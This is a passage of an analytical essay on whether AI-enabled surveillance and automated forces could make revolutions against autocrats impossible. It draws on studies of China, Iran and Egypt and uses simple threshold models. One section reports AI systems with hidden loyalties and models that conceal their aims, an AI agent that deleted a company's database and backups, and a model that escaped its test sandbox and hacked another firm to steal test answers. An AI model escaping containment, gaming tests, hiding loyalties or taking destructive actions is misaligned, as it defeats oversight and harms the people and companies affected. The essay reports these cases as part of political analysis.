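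### From a camera to an arrest

To stop an uprising before it forms, a state has to collect data, identify the people in it, predict which of them will organise, and act on the prediction. China has gone furthest with all four. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million surveillance cameras there, one for every two citizens, though Truex puts the number at 400 million. For years, Chinese cities bought systems that did not work together, but the authorities have begun linking them across provinces in two regions with a combined population of about 283 million.

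AI is good at identifying people. Weber reports that language models can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie. Predicting who will organise an uprising is much harder, because the police have to pick out a few people from millions who have done nothing yet.

The state can then act without sending anyone, for example by cancelling a dissident's train ticket or stopping a connected car from starting. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that both suggests decisions and carries them out, beginning in Yichang and Wuyishan. Humans still set its goals and approve the crucial decisions. Chinese police robots are allowed to point out suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. The state still relies on millions of informers and on officers who knock on doors.

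### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

The best evidence that such tools work comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest.

This makes the AI's effect hard to measure. If the most restless places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could suggest that AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police buy. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China was among the strongest. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured unrest led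 to less of it where the police already had more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, so police seem to benefit from identifying people, not just filming them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either. This is evidence against the explanation that places with more police AI simply had more modern local governments.

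Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs. So AI seems to replace some human work.

The basic estimate of a quarter is only weakly significant, though it becomes firmer when the comparison allows for population. It measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, perhaps because police buy most where they expect trouble. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a demand for aid or a threat of a boycott. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

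*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. AI could still be holding protest below the level it would otherwise have reached. Most Chinese protests involve dozens or a few hundred people and target local officials, according to *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, 2022). A government can tolerate thousands of these protests as long as they stay separate.

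### Do digitally repressive regimes last longer?

Weber writes that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than those that don't. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) only partly supports this. It covers dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 and uses experts' ratings of how much each government censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media.

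When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in a given year fell by four to six percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Regimes with one more unit of digital repression also had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average of a little under 4%.

That second result would be a large effect if it were reliable, equal to a third of the risk. But it disappeared under some other statistical methods. It also comes from comparing different regimes, and a regime that censors more may be stronger in other ways. When Frantz and her co-authors compared each regime with its own past, the effect on survival was close to zero. The sample contains only 41 collapses, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. The ratings also cover censorship and internet shutdowns much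 better than AI.

Successful prevention is hard to see in such data. Dragu and Lupu suggest that massacres may have become rarer partly because governments now stop the mass protests that used to provoke them. They cite Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government made poor use of digital surveillance and fell in 2011, while Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's has used it widely and, when they wrote in 2022, had faced no comparable movement. But Sisi's government had also killed hundreds of protesters in 2013 and imprisoned many thousands of opponents, which may explain the lack of a mass movement just as well.

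### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) most directly challenge the idea that surveillance can prevent an uprising. They accept that AI can identify a known suspect, but doubt that it can find unknown ones. A predictive system gives people risk scores, and someone has to choose the score at which it flags a person to the police. A low cut-off flags many innocent people, who resent it, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the *calibration dilemma*, and they think better AI can shift it but not eliminate it.

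During the pandemic, China's Health Code gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were free to travel or even leave home. Some people ended up in quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal.

That November, ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, and many people blamed the city's lockdown. Protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to delete. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its pandemic rules. It also detained some of these White Paper protesters.

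These events fit the calibration dilemma only loosely. The Health Code was meant to find infections, not dissidents. In Henan, officials apparently knew whom they wanted to stop, so the scandal came from abuse of the system rather than statistical error. The lockdowns angered people because they confined whole cities, including residents whom no algorithm had misjudged. The White Paper protests are better evidence of a simpler failure, since the most heavily watched country in the world did not stop large protests from breaking out in several cities at once. Surveillance also did not spare the government from having to make a major concession to the protesters.

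Iran's surveillance failed at a different step, enforcement. After the protests of 2022, the government installed cameras to detect women who broke the hijab law, but many women kept breaking it. Cameras can detect 100,000 uncovered women, but the police still have to act against each one. The cameras also did not deter millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026, and the government resorted to mass killing.

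### Ten threats in a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of the innocent. It will probably catch nine or ten of the threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat.

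They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the false-alarm rate is one of the numbers in it, and better AI could lower that rate. If the system still catches 99% of real threats, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million people | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
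| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a city of a million people would have about 110 suspects, whom a small police unit could investigate one by one. As Anastasopoulos and Lian say, there is still a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, but it would no longer be much of a burden.

Even 10,000 false alarms might not trouble a determined government. The Stasi had more than 6,000 employees for every million East Germans, so each would have had fewer than two to check. At an hour per check, six full-time officials could finish in about a year. A language model could also discard the obvious mistakes first, though people who look suspicious to one system will often look suspicious to another.

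The argument also assumes that false alarms cause a dangerous backlash. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that Chinese officials willingly accept many false positives to avoid missing a threat. She thinks a backlash comes only when repression reaches a large share of the population, as the lockdowns did. Her colleague Molly Roberts added that a more accurate system might provoke less resentment and so be stronger. In the worked example, false alarms affect 1% of the population, and far fewer if the police only read the flagged people's messages.

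A better objection is that the police may never learn how accurate their system is. A bank finds out which payments were fraudulent when customers complain. But if police detain a woman for a protest she has not yet organised, they will never know whether she would have organised it. They could leave some suspects alone and watch what they do, but that risks letting a real organiser go ahead.

The number of people who pose a threat also changes with events. On a quiet day, perhaps ten people in a city would try to start an uprising. After the police shoot a student, 50,000 might join one, most of whom have never done anything political. Threats are then no longer rare, so false alarms are no longer the main difficulty. The government may instead have more correct alarms than officers to act on them.

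### What if the system reads everything?

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that prediction will keep failing because citizens adapt and officials distort the data. Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and internet users in China invent code words. A model trained on last month's behaviour may miss these new tactics.

The political scientist Eddie Yang found a related problem in censorship. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censors Chinese material less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people don't write the sentences the software needs to learn from. Accuracy falls further in a crisis, when people start saying what they think. More data doesn't easily fix this, though data from free countries helps. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*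 (Law, 2026) adds that foreign posts are only partly useful because political slang inside China is so different, and that human censors still decide ambiguous cases.

Capable language models probably weaken this objection. They can often work out a new pun from context, without thousands of labelled examples, and their training data usually includes a great deal of uncensored writing. Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, so it does not show how well current models would do. A security ministry could use versions of China's chatbots without the restrictions that make the public ones awkward for this purpose. Under those restrictions, Pan once lost a whole DeepSeek conversation about visiting the Great Wall because Mao Zedong came up.

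However, people can keep their plans out of the data that models analyse by talking in person and leaving their phones at home. If only a few do so, their silence may attract attention. If many do, the state loses its data, but the organisers also lose their quickest way of reaching people, which can slow the movement down. Protests that use blank sheets of paper are also hard to predict. Any good model would understand the sheets once crowds were holding them up, but a government needs an earlier warning to prevent the protest.

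Distortion by officials seems easier to reduce. Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant. Weber describes China's leaders building direct feeds from cameras and sensors so that they depend less on officials' reports. If a system also read complaints, court files and private messages, local officials could hide much less. But someone would still choose its settings, and the companies selling it would still have reason to overstate how well it works.

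Officials can watch a crowd grow and still misjudge what will happen next, as they did in Kaifeng in 2024. Students in the nearby city of Zhengzhou took up cycling there at night, 65 kilometres each way, to eat dumplings. The authorities watched for weeks with drones, cameras and AI, but they were still unprepared when tens of thousands of cyclists blocked the highway in November, and abruptly banned the rides. Better data would not have prevented this, because nobody had hidden anything. A more capable system might have judged the situation better, but officers would still have had to act on its warning.

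### Organisers and crowds

Surveillance is most effective against people who have to plan together. Suppose that the police have a 5% chance each month of detecting any given member of a secret group, and that one detection exposes everyone. If the detections are independent, a group of n people gets through a month undetected with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten people and 0.6% for a hundred. A crowd that forms within a day of some outrage gives the police much less time to detect it.

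A heavily watched country may still have sudden protests but lose the unions, parties and networks that could turn them into a lasting movement. Such organisations can keep a strike going or negotiate with generals, so surveillance might make an uprising easier to defeat even when it fails to prevent one. It may also help explain the neglect of strikes that Chenoweth blames for recent movements' failures, though nobody has shown how much.

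People also stay at home because they *believe* the state is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The bluff saves the state a lot of work, but it depends on people not seeing the system fail. If thousands march and nobody stops them, everyone watching learns that marching is safer than they thought. The same fear leads people to hide their discontent, so the ruler may not know how many would march.

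There is little sign so far that surveillance replaces force. Frantz and her co-authors found that when dictatorships increased digital repression, torture and political killings rose too. Egypt's government broke into dissidents' phones and used what it found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, the political scientist Anita Gohdes finds that online surveillance goes with more selective violence, while internet shutdowns go with violence that is larger in scale and more indiscriminate. Surveillance may therefore let a government hurt fewer people to the same effect, but someone still has to make the arrests. It has not obviously made repression cheap either. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

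How much surveillance reduces the force a ruler needs depends on whether it makes uprisings less likely to form or less likely to succeed. Suppose an uprising has a 10% chance of forming in any year and a 30% chance of succeeding once formed. The chance that one succeeds within twenty years is about 46%. If surveillance halves the chance that an uprising forms, this falls to 26%. The ruler is much safer but has not reached the threshold, because an uprising that does form is as likely to succeed as before. If surveillance also weakens the movement's organisation enough to halve its chance of success, the twenty-year risk falls to 14%.

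Surveillance can therefore reduce the number of armed machines a ruler needs in an ordinary year, but it does less to reduce the number needed in the worst year, and prevention may make that year harder to predict. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preventing dissent from suppressing it once it appears, and its model implies that prevention makes protest less predictable. If a government stops the protests it can foresee, the ones that remain are mostly surprises. A ruler who relied on surveillance and kept only a small armed force would be very vulnerable to them.

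## Whom would a ruler with automated forces still depend on?

A ruler who replaced soldiers, police and clerks with machines would still need people to build and repair the machines and to report what they detect. Those people could betray him too. So automation might only move his dependence from a large group to a smaller one, which is the most serious objection to the claim that AI would make revolution impossible.

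Political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security technologist Bruce Schneier make this case at length in their Foreign Affairs article *The AI Autocrat* (2026). They start from a problem that dictators have always had with their own staff.

### Loyalty and competence

Dictators have often preferred loyal subordinates to able ones, because able subordinates are more dangerous. A general who wins wars, for example, is also well placed to lead a coup. Political scientists call this the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. Choosing loyalty leaves a state that governs badly and copes poorly with crises. Gunitsky's essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which summarises and extends the article, quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that the mediocrity of "crackpots and fools" was the best guarantee of their loyalty.

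A dictator can use AI to depend less on subordinates' loyalty, either by monitoring them so closely that shirking and plotting become risky or by replacing them. AI replacements won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when the Channel One editor ran onto the set of the Russian network's evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, said that a growing number of its anchors did not exist. She later added that these AI anchors need no salary and that the police won't search their homes.

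A newsreader is fairly easy to replace, because the job is to read out a text that someone else has approved. The people who approve the text are a greater threat to a dictator, and their work is harder to automate.

### Watching the officials

Monitoring officials requires much less capable AI than replacing them does, and China has tried it for years. Its Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases for signs of embezzlement and nepotism. According to Chen's 2019 South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, the system had helped catch 8,721 officials while running in only 30 counties and cities. China has nearly 3,000 county-level areas. Officials resisted the system, and local governments began to withdraw it.

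Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. If so, the episode supports the objection, since a ruler who needs officials to run the country can't easily impose a system that threatens thousands of them at once.

But the retreat did not last. In March 2025 inspectors in the city of Suihua used the DeepSeek language model to find three dead people who were still receiving old-age subsidies, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In another case DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace a bribery network through 20 shell companies, which would have taken investigators three months. In early 2026 eight Chinese agencies called for AI to flag irregularities in public bidding and supervise the committees that review bids, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

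These systems still give their findings to human inspectors. According to Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, a researcher who worked on Zero Trust said it was good at pointing out corrupt officials but bad at explaining how it had reached its conclusions. Humans always made the final decision. Today's language models can produce an explanation for almost anything, but someone still has to check whether it is true. A ruler who monitors officials this way therefore comes to depend more on the inspectors.

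Corrupt officials may still be loyal. As La Boétie observed, officials defend a tyrant partly because they share his profits, so a system that caught every corrupt official would remove one of their reasons to stay loyal. A ruler might instead keep the evidence and use it only against officials who caused trouble.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) calls civil servants who delay bad orders, leak them or refuse to cooperate democracy's "quiet sentinels". She expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies build new legal protections. If she is right, the automation share is an incomplete measure of the danger. Constant surveillance makes an official much less likely to refuse an order, but it doesn't change the share, because the official still has to agree to each act. A ruler could therefore gain a good part of the benefit of automation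 without dismissing anyone.

### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier use the term "digital praetorians" for the engineers and data scientists who would build, maintain and retrain an autocrat's AI systems. The name comes from the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which ended up choosing emperors. The engineers' and data scientists' work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they can influence which threats a system flags, whose posts it suppresses and what information reaches the palace, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

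When Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his mercenaries towards Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds, and would then depend on the engineers who run it. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the right moment. Gunitsky points out that the Praetorians did not have to kill Nero, because they could abandon him for a rival.

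Some governments already treat technical specialists carefully. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to keep all its engineers because it can't know in advance which few it will need. These concessions are good evidence that scarce engineers can bargain, but weaker evidence that rulers fear betrayal, because any modern economy needs programmers. The engineers also won nothing for the wider public.

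A ruler could protect himself from engineers who can only hide information by having several teams do the same job, but this works badly against engineers who command weapons. Suppose three teams each run a separate warning system, and each has an independent 10% chance of siding with a challenger in a crisis. The chance that all three hide the danger is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If each team controls armed machines instead, the chance that at least one turns on the ruler is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

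Meanwhile, the ruler would also have to keep the old elite content. An essay in Fortune (2026) examines why opening up the economy has made some autocracies more violent. It argues that insiders such as party officials and officers fear that a new business class will later force its way into power, and that a dictator who alienates strong insiders risks a coup. A new class of AI engineers and executives could frighten insiders in the same way.

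### The last mile

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that "seeing is not enforcing". Somebody still has to go to the suspect's door, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

Better surveillance could even make a ruler depend more on the police. Suppose a city's officers can follow up 100 cases a day, and a new system raises genuine alerts from 100 a day to 1,000. The ruler must now ignore nine alerts in ten or hire many more officers. The officers are then in a stronger position to ask for higher pay or to decide which cases not to pursue.

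In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif (2026) sees less need for enforcement because he expects people to obey mainly out of fear of being watched. He cites a March 2026 study that found eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, over $470 million of it in Nigeria. The cameras cluster where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place.

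Bencherif and Lian may both be right, because the "panopticon bluff" can replace most arrests until a large crowd defies it. Lian's objection applies to states that have automated their surveillance but not their use of force, so it would no longer hold if machines could reliably detain people. Gunitsky and Schneier's objection might still hold in that case.

### Suppliers abroad

Few autocracies can build the most advanced AI themselves. Chinese firms and banks supply or finance much of the African equipment that Bencherif describes, and Israeli firms provide other parts. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirati government's AI ambitions, which include a plan to hand half of the government's operations to AI agents. Even in China, private companies rather than state agencies build the leading models.

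A US government order in June 2026 showed how quickly such a supply can stop. Anthropic, another American AI company, released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, it shut off both models for everyone. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

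According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government issued the order because it was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The order was not aimed at any autocrat, and it was legally doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export-control law, which had governed transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model.

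A foreign police force that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight. It could probably have switched to another model, since Anthropic's others stayed available. Eighteen days without the best model would be a nuisance for most offices, but an uprising can succeed in less time than that. The government in Kyiv gave in after seventeen days in 2004, and Nepal's prime minister resigned the day after the police shootings.

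A supplier's power over the ruler depends on what it supplies. A foreign company that runs the model on its own computers can cut him off at once, but it can't withdraw a model whose files he has already downloaded, and some Chinese developers publish their model files for anyone to download. Chips that have already arrived keep working, so an embargo on new ones takes effect slowly, as the old ones fail or become outdated. A ruler who ran a downloaded model on his own chips would therefore have little to fear from a sudden cutoff ordered by Washington. His model might be less capable than the best American one, but it may still be good enough to watch an unarmed population.

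Some rulers may even prefer foreign suppliers. Byzantine emperors recruited their Varangian Guard from abroad because foreigners had no local following and no relatives in rival factions. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince spent half a billion dollars on a battalion of foreigners to put down internal revolts, raised by a company belonging to the American security contractor Erik Prince. Gunitsky thinks renting AI from OpenAI may be a digital version of this, except that the Varangians stayed loyal because nobody else protected them, whereas an American company answers to the American government. Renting may therefore reduce the risk of a palace coup while giving a foreign patron more power over the ruler.

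### Would this dependence protect the public?

The ruler may not always depend on engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Software maintenance is among the jobs in an automated state that AI is most likely to take over. Electricians and repair crews would be needed for longer. They could stop a data centre, but everyone would notice, and they couldn't quietly change which threats the ruler hears about, as engineers could.

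Foreign suppliers may also side with the ruler. A patron that can cut off his AI may keep it running through an uprising, perhaps because it wants his oil or a military base. The ruler would then have to make concessions to the patron rather than to his own people. The June order came from American worries about security, and it would be optimistic to expect the power to cut off AI to be used mainly to help other countries' protesters.

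The remaining engineers would be a check on the ruler, but a poor substitute for an army drawn from the public, even though one engineer's refusal could matter more than one soldier's. Suppose that 2% of people would refuse to help put down an uprising, whatever the consequences for themselves. An army of 100,000 would contain about 2,000 of them, and the other 98,000 soldiers could do their work. In a team of 40 engineers who each decide independently, there is about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) that at least one would refuse, and one engineer with the right access might be able to disable the whole force.

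The public may be less safe with the engineers than the comparison so far suggests, because a ruler can investigate 40 people much more thoroughly than 100,000, pay them lavishly and watch them all the time. If careful selection cuts the share who would refuse to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the 40 would refuse falls to about 8%. If the system is also designed so that no engineer can disable it alone, the ruler is in danger only if at least two would refuse, and the chance of that is about 0.3%.

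Soldiers also have more in common with the crowd than engineers do, since the food prices that bring people into the street affect conscripts too. An engineer whom the ruler has chosen, housed and paid well may gain very little if the crowd wins. Such engineers are more likely to use their leverage for themselves, as Batista did in Cuba.

### Coups without revolutions

If only a few people can disable or redirect a ruler's forces, he may be safe from the public but still in danger from those few. The objection therefore refutes the version of the claim in which an automated regime can never fall. It is much weaker against the version that matters to the public, because a coup can replace one unaccountable ruler with another.

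The public may gain little from a ruler's dependence on his guards. In AD 193 Rome's Praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, who promised each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. Crowds in Rome jeered at Julianus and called for help from a general in the provinces. Another general, Septimius Severus, marched on the city and replaced Julianus about nine weeks into his reign. Severus then replaced the guard with soldiers from his own legions, and the public's position stayed the same.

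A plotter who overthrew the ruler would also gain control of the automated forces. If those forces obeyed whoever held the right credentials, the new ruler could, from the first day, be as safe from an uprising as the old one had been. Human armies rarely switch loyalty so easily, and new rulers have often had to win support from soldiers and the public, which they might do by freeing prisoners or promising elections. A plotter who took over a reliable robot force would have less reason to make such concessions.

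Fear of a coup could indirectly help the public. A ruler who distrusted his engineers might keep a human force strong enough to storm the data centre and shut the machines down. Those soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides, so the ruler's fear might keep a country below the threshold for years. But he would then face the guardianship dilemma again.

An uprising might also succeed during a struggle over the controls. If two factions both claim to command the machines, or one has locked the other out, the force may do nothing for several days. A country that is normally past the threshold could briefly fall below it during such a crisis. This gives the public a much worse chance than the old safeguard did, because it depends on a split that the public can neither cause nor predict.

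### Can the ruler trust the machines?

A ruler who no longer needed engineers or suppliers would still depend entirely on how the AI systems behaved. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a king has a similar problem. The king is paranoid and kills his ministers and his family so that nobody is left to betray him. He then has himself mechanically extended throughout his capital, but when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

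Automated forces might refuse some orders. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful requests, and the model would still refuse them when a ruler rents it. But if the ruler makes the law, a model that refuses only unlawful orders may refuse very little. The ruler could also look for a more compliant model, and would need to find only one that was good enough.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties to someone other than the ruler. In the most worrying case that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the head of an AI company orders AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, so a whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their real aims until they can act on them. Systems with a hidden loyalty would look the same as systems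 with *singular loyalty* to the ruler until the two loyalties conflicted. A ruler who bought the systems abroad might lack the expertise to check them. He would then depend on the people he hired to do it, and they could betray him too.

Finally, AI systems may pursue a goal in ways that nobody intended. Barath Raghavan and Schneier compare them to the genies of folklore. In April 2026 an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Both systems were trying to complete their assigned tasks. A security system ordered to keep reported unrest low might underreport unrest, as local officials have long done, leaving the ruler as badly informed as before.

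The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators have more to fear from AI than democracies do. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. It would meet fewer obstacles in a dictatorship, where power is concentrated.

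This seems right as long as those institutions reach their own judgements, which they may do less often if they all consult the same AI. Molly Roberts told Truex that information is becoming centralised again, because a few companies own the best models and everyone goes to them for answers. If judges, legislators and journalists all relied on the same faulty model, the separation between them would protect a democracy less than Harari expects.

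Untrustworthy machines are a problem for a ruler, but they don't necessarily help the public. A system that refuses to fire on a crowd protects the people in it. But a system with a hidden loyalty serves whoever planted that loyalty, and one with its own goals might be no safer for the public than for the ruler.

A ruler's doubts about whether his machines would obey could still protect people. He can test them on small crowds, but he cannot know how they would act against half a million people until he sends them. The same uncertainty about soldiers has sometimes made rulers hold back. Doubt would restrain a cautious ruler even if the machines would have obeyed, but an overconfident ruler would discover a fault only after giving the order.

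## Can the threshold be located before it is crossed?

A ruler who doubts his machines and a public that hopes for help from the soldiers would both like to know how much automation is enough to make an uprising fail, but neither can test this without an uprising. A small model helps show what they would have to find out.

### A model of the threshold

The model is only an illustration and comes from no published source. Set the full strength of the state's forces at 1. Let *a* be the automation share, so that machines supply *a* of that strength and humans supply the remaining 1 − a. In an uprising, a share *d* of the human personnel joins the crowd, which also has some strength of its own, *m*. The uprising wins if its side is the stronger:

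m + (1 − a)d > 1 − (1 − a)d

Defectors appear on both sides of the formula because the crowd gains the strength that the state loses. The uprising therefore succeeds only while *a* is below the threshold, a*:

a* = 1 − (1 − m)/(2d)

If the defectors only go home, the state loses them but the crowd gains nothing, and the threshold drops to 1 − (1 − m)/d. For a crowd with a tenth of the state's strength, the results are:

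| Share of human personnel who defect | Threshold if they join the crowd | Threshold if they go home |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | none |
| 60% | 25% | none |
| 80% | 44% | none |
| 100% | 55% | 10% |

"None" means that the crowd would lose even to an army without any machines.

The threshold can lie far below full automation. If 60% of the soldiers would change sides, the ruler needs machines for only a quarter of his force. Anyone watching for an all-robot army would therefore notice the danger much too late.

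The threshold also depends on d, which nobody can observe beforehand. Take a country that has automated 20% of its forces. If half of its soldiers would join an uprising, the threshold is 10% and the country has already passed it. If 70% would join, the threshold is 36% and the country is well short of it. Its machines, budget and troop numbers are the same in both cases.

Even if every soldier changed sides, the threshold could not be higher than (1 + m)/2, which is 55% here. So an observer who knew only a and m could sometimes be sure that a country had passed the threshold, but never that it had not.

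The model leaves out a great deal, including strikes, hacked machines and the officials who keep the state running. It also assumes that strength, rather than nerve, determines the outcome. Real governments often give up once the army stays in its barracks, but in the model they do so only if the crowd is strong. If m is 0.5, perhaps because the crowd can shut down the capital, and 80% of the soldiers go home, the threshold is about 38%.

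The value of d is also unlikely to stay fixed, because soldiers who expect the machines to save the government have less reason to desert it. If d starts at 80% and falls by five percentage points for every ten points of automation, the threshold is about 30% instead of 44%. A ruler who knew which soldiers would join the crowd could also lower the threshold by replacing only them. With d at 60%, this would put the threshold at 15%, compared with 25% if he replaced soldiers at random.

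### Why discontent stays out of sight

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained why rulers usually don't know. He distinguished a person's private preference, which would decide their vote in a secret ballot, from the preference they show in public. *Preference falsification* means hiding the private preference behind the public one, usually out of fear.

In Kuran's model, people choose a public stand by weighing the discomfort of pretending and the reward or punishment the stand brings, which depends on how many others take it. He leaves out their influence on who governs, because one voice hardly changes that. The people who hate the government most speak out first, while the opposition still looks small. That makes it a little safer for people who dislike the government slightly less to speak out next. A government with almost everyone's public support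 can therefore lose it within days.

Some people count for more than others in this process, as a lieutenant in the capital does compared with a peasant in a remote region, to use Kuran's example. Soldiers have as much reason as anyone to hide what they think, so the share who would defect is one of the hardest things to learn about a country.

The revolution of February 1917 surprised even professional revolutionaries. Lenin had predicted in a speech in Switzerland earlier that year that his generation would die before the revolution came. Both the Tsar's friends and his enemies had considered the army reliable. But the regiments that normally protected him in Petrograd were away at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits who had more in common with the crowd. The replacement units disintegrated when they met the protesters.

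Iran's revolution was no easier to foresee. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study called Iran an island of stability. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told his close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, his aides were still trying to arrange his next place of exile, because his visa for France ran only until the following April.

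The same thing happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. When the Allensbach Institute polled East Germans a few months later, about three quarters said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. In February 2011, Kuran applied his theory to the Arab uprisings in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate. A Tunisian vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, had set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police, and the protests that followed drove out rulers who had held power for decades.

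Kuran also proposed a measure of how close a country is to revolution. He defined its "revolutionary potential" as the shift in public support that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected support needed to start one. In one of his examples, the opposition would end up with 80% support once people expected it to have more than 50%, so the potential is 0.3. In another, it would end up with everyone's support once people expected it to have more than 20%, so the potential is 0.8. Public support for the opposition is zero in both examples, so an outsider could not tell the two countries apart.

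Evidence collected after a revolution is not much help either. Once the revolution has won, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. Historians who rely on their accounts will overestimate how many were ready to defect, and Kuran thinks this partly explains why revolutions look inevitable in hindsight.

The weakness of Kuran's theory is that it explains surprises by something nobody can see. A quiet country may be on the brink of revolution or full of contented people, and the theory fits both. Cascades also seem uncommon. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) simulated a version of Kuran's model on a computer to examine why they are possible but rare.

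Social media made communication easier, but this was not enough to solve the problem, since the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell during the 2010s. Some people had hoped it would be enough, because citizens could discover how many others agreed with them. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a critique of the use of cascade models for the Arab uprisings, describes this popular story, which implied that states that depended on hidden opinions had become newly vulnerable.

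### How one soldier can change the result

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This report uses the term *trigger number* instead, to avoid confusion with the threshold of automation.

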